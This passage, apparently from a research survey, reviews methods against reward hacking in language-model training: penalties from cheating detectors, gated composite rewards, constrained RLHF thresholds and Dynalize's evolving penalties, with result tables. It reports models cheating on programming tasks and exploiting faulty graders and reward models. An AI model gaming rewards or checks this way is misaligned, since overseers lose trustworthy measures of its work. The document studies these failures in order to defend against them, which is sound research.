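Another option is to drop flagged responses from training instead of penalising them. In the small model, this slows the spread of violations but cannot stop it, because the violations that remain still earn a reward of 1.5, compared with 1 for compliant responses. In the experiment, dropping responses did not help when the detector was a language model judge.

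The best detector can also depend on the penalty's weight. *hacktrace* (2026) compared its own detector of cheating on programming tasks with one based on self-reports, using each as a penalty subtracted from the reward. After long training with a weight of 1, none of the passing responses involved cheating when the penalty used *hacktrace*'s detector, compared with 50.9 per cent when it used the self-report detector. With a weight of 0.5, *hacktrace*'s detector did worse than the self-report detector.

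When detection is accurate, small penalties may be enough. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and had some access during training to whether a response had really cheated. Cheating stayed below 20 per cent, and performance on the true task kept improving.

### A faulty reward under each method

In the experiment with a faulty grader described earlier, Li, Woo and colleagues rewarded negative final answers, although only about 5 per cent of the problems have a negative answer. They tested this reward with versions of all four methods. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within four attempts and the percentage of answers that were negative.

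| Training | 1.7B solved | 1.7B negative | 4B solved | 4B negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 3.6 | 63.4 | 3.9 |
| Equal sum | 2.6 | 99.9 | 4.1 | 100.0 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 3.5 | 99.9 | 4.0 | 91.9 |
| Each standardised separately | 3.3 | 99.9 | 2.1 | 100.0 |
| Gate on correctness | 49.4 | 3.3 | 63.2 | 4.1 |

The gate worked because the correctness score was accurate and controlled the faulty score. If the faulty score had controlled the correctness score instead, the gate would have rewarded only negative answers.

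The researchers chose the controlling score without being told which score was faulty. They trained a policy on each score alone for 300 steps and picked the score that moved the policy least. On the mathematics tasks, the other scores moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as far. The researchers acknowledge that a score can move the policy little and still be wrong.

The multiplier's failure depends on its thresholds. An upper limit near the natural rate of 5 per cent would have ruled out a policy that almost always answers with a negative number, but the designer would have needed to know that rate to set the limit.

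### Holding each score at its useful limit

The multiplier in that test came from *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* by Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023). They proposed raising each score in a composite reward only up to its "proxy point", the value beyond which a higher score means lower quality.

The experiment trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One score, METEOR, measured how closely a reply matched the wording of the real human reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of six other automatic measures of wording and diversity was used in place of human ratings. This average was chosen because it fell when either score rose too far, so the experiment tests a remedy for over-optimisation but does not show how common the problem is.

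To locate the proxy points, they first trained policies on each score alone, with five random seeds and no KL penalty. In both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell. They then used the data from all the runs to fit a surface predicting the evaluation score for each pair of intent and METEOR scores, and took its highest point. Because the two scores are correlated, this point differed from the peaks found for each score separately. The thresholds in the main experiments were 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR.

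An invented example shows how interaction between scores can move the points where quality peaks. Suppose scores a and b both rise with length, and quality is 2(a + b) − (a + b)². If either score stays at 0, quality peaks when the other is 1. But holding both at 1 gives a quality of 0, while holding both at 0.5 gives 1.

The researchers compared five methods.

| Method | Objective | Requirement for each score | Outcome |
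|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Raise a weighted sum, with a KL penalty | None | Below the best two |
| PPO-SAT | Reduce the squared distance from the thresholds, with fixed weights | None | Below the best two |
| All-PPO | Raise a weighted sum | At most its threshold | Below the best two, unstable |
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the original model | At least its threshold | Second |
| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the original model | Equal to its threshold | Best at the end |

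In ξ-PPO, a function keeps each multiplier between −1 and 1. When a multiplier is negative, training lowers a score that has passed its threshold. μ-PPO has no such correction, and its intent score drifted above 0.48.

The comparison was fair to the fixed weights, because the researchers picked the best weights from ten runs, the same number they had used to find the proxy points. When training ran three times as long, ξ-PPO held up better than PPO, whose weights suited the original training length. Setting the thresholds 10 per cent higher or lower gave worse final results, as did using the separate proxy points.

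Finding the thresholds takes a lot of compute. Ten search runs and one final run, each of 128,000 steps, total about 1.4 million steps. A variant that adjusted the thresholds during a single run of 256,000 steps also performed well, but the workable range of thresholds was small enough that the search may have started close to a good answer. Every version needs some access to the true measure of quality, which Moskovitz and colleagues list as a weakness.

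### Later evidence on composite rewards and limits

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested a Lagrangian limit on the score from a single reward model, using Alpaca-7B. They used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. The multiplier kept the score used in training near its threshold, but the gold score continued to change, and training was unstable. Policies with the same average score can differ in quality, so a limit on the score alone does not determine quality.

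This may be because, in their data, the smaller reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9 per cent of comparisons when the responses used only wording that its training data supported, but on 58.1 per cent when they included unsupported wording. Their own method, which penalises unsupported wording directly, reached the highest gold score, though as its developers they had a reason to favour it over the limit.

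A composite reward can rise while quality falls even when every score in it is correct, as in the runs that ended in nine-token answers. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) added valid scores for accuracy, format and length with equal weight in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. Between steps 35 and 40 of training on mathematics, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

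They then raised the weights of scores that were lagging, unstable or no longer improving. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on three test sets was 55.9 per cent before training. It ended at 60.7 per cent with the adjusted weights and 37.5 per cent with fixed weights. Format compliance was 70.2 per cent with the adjusted weights and 94.4 per cent with fixed weights. If the total rises while accuracy falls, a designer should therefore check the weights as well as the scores.

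### Writing new penalties during training

Dynalize, a method from October 2026, leaves the flawed score in place and adds a penalty for each flaw that appears. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, use the reward

reward model's score − 0.5 × number of active penalties that apply

Every five training steps, a language model called the proposer reads 32 responses, two from each of 16 groups, along with their scores. It looks for bad habits in the responses that scored above their group's average. It can propose a penalty only if it finds the habit in at least two groups, and a second check rejects duplicates. A smaller model then checks every new response against all the active penalties. A penalty lapses when no sampled response triggers it. OpenAI's rule-based rewards were similar but used a list fixed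 before training.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on each of two tasks, counselling and creative writing. The counselling reward model learned from psychologists' preferences. MindEval, a benchmark of simulated conversations, measured counselling quality from 1 to 6. The creative writing benchmark used a scale from 0 to 100. The final scores below are averages over steps 150 to 200.

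| Task and training | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Final reward model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Writing, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark score fell. About 60 per cent of counselling replies eventually started with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The final benchmark scores with Dynalize were higher than the best scores from training on the reward model alone, so stopping that training early would not have matched them.

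About half of Dynalize's final lead in counselling comes from one of MindEval's five criteria, which covers natural, unrepetitive language. Dynalize led by 1.14 points on that criterion and by 0.19 to 0.35 on the others. The same language model wrote the penalties and judged the benchmark, but two other judges gave Dynalize similar or larger leads in counselling. No human clinicians rated the results.

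The only baseline was training on the reward model alone. A run with a fixed list of penalties would show whether updating the list matters. That test is especially relevant because the proposer's instructions already list long replies, stacked questions and formulaic openings as typical flaws. A run with a limit on the reward model's score would allow a comparison between Dynalize and the method of Moskovitz and colleagues.

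In a multi-turn test, the policy generated up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model received the earlier replies as input, so it could have given repetitive replies lower scores. Even so, the benchmark score rose and then fell without penalties, whereas it stayed high with Dynalize.

The researchers also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 comparisons to its original 30,000, each pairing a high-scoring response that triggered no penalty with one that triggered a penalty. Accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, from 78.48 to 78.61 per cent. When they trained a new policy on the repaired model alone, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, while Dynalize did better.

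Baldo and colleagues conclude that a policy will probably find new flaws after each repair, and they describe the new penalties as mostly different from the old ones. Some are different, such as the penalty for one-word sign-offs like "Night." But stacked questions, repetition of the patient's words and long explanations of the reasons for an exercise are on both lists, so the repair may have failed to remove the original flaws.

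### A limit or a new penalty

A limit on a flawed score works even if nobody knows what the flaw is, but the designer needs a trusted measure of quality to set it. The limit also blocks real improvements that would raise the score further. A new penalty for the flaw lets the score keep rising as quality improves, but a person or model must recognise the flaw and describe it well enough for a judge to detect.

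Each new penalty relies on a detector that makes its own errors. With Dynalize's weight of 0.5, a habit that adds 0.2 to the reward model's score lowers the expected total reward only if the judge catches it more than 40 per cent of the time. Dynalize used the same weight in both tasks, although the reward model's final score was about 1 in counselling and 12 in writing. A penalty for something harmless has the same effect as a systematic false positive.

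Dynalize is also likely to miss rare flaws. If a flaw appears at random in 1 per cent of responses, each inspection has about a 4 per cent chance of finding it in two groups, and the chance over 40 inspections is about 80 per cent. If the flaw appears in one response per thousand, the chance over all 40 inspections is only about 2 per cent. Missing a verbal habit matters little, but missing dangerous advice matters a great deal. A limit on an average score would not catch these flaws either.

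Both remedies also miss errors that every evaluator shares. Suppose a counselling reply gives false but convincing advice about a drug. If the trusted measure also gives it a high score, measured quality never falls, so there is no proxy point to find. If the proposer doesn't detect the error, it writes no penalty for it.

Collecting more of the same scores does not reveal the signal's errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for a pass-or-fail checker that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Changing which accepted responses are truly correct would leave every reward and update the same, so a monitor that relies only on the training record could not detect the difference. A language model that inspects responses can bring in outside knowledge, but only about errors it can recognise.

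Moya and colleagues instead audit some of the accepted responses for correctness and use the results to adjust each update. In simple simulated tasks and with a language model, this reduced accepted errors and increased correct responses. The method works only if the correction outweighs the reward that the faulty checker still gives to errors.
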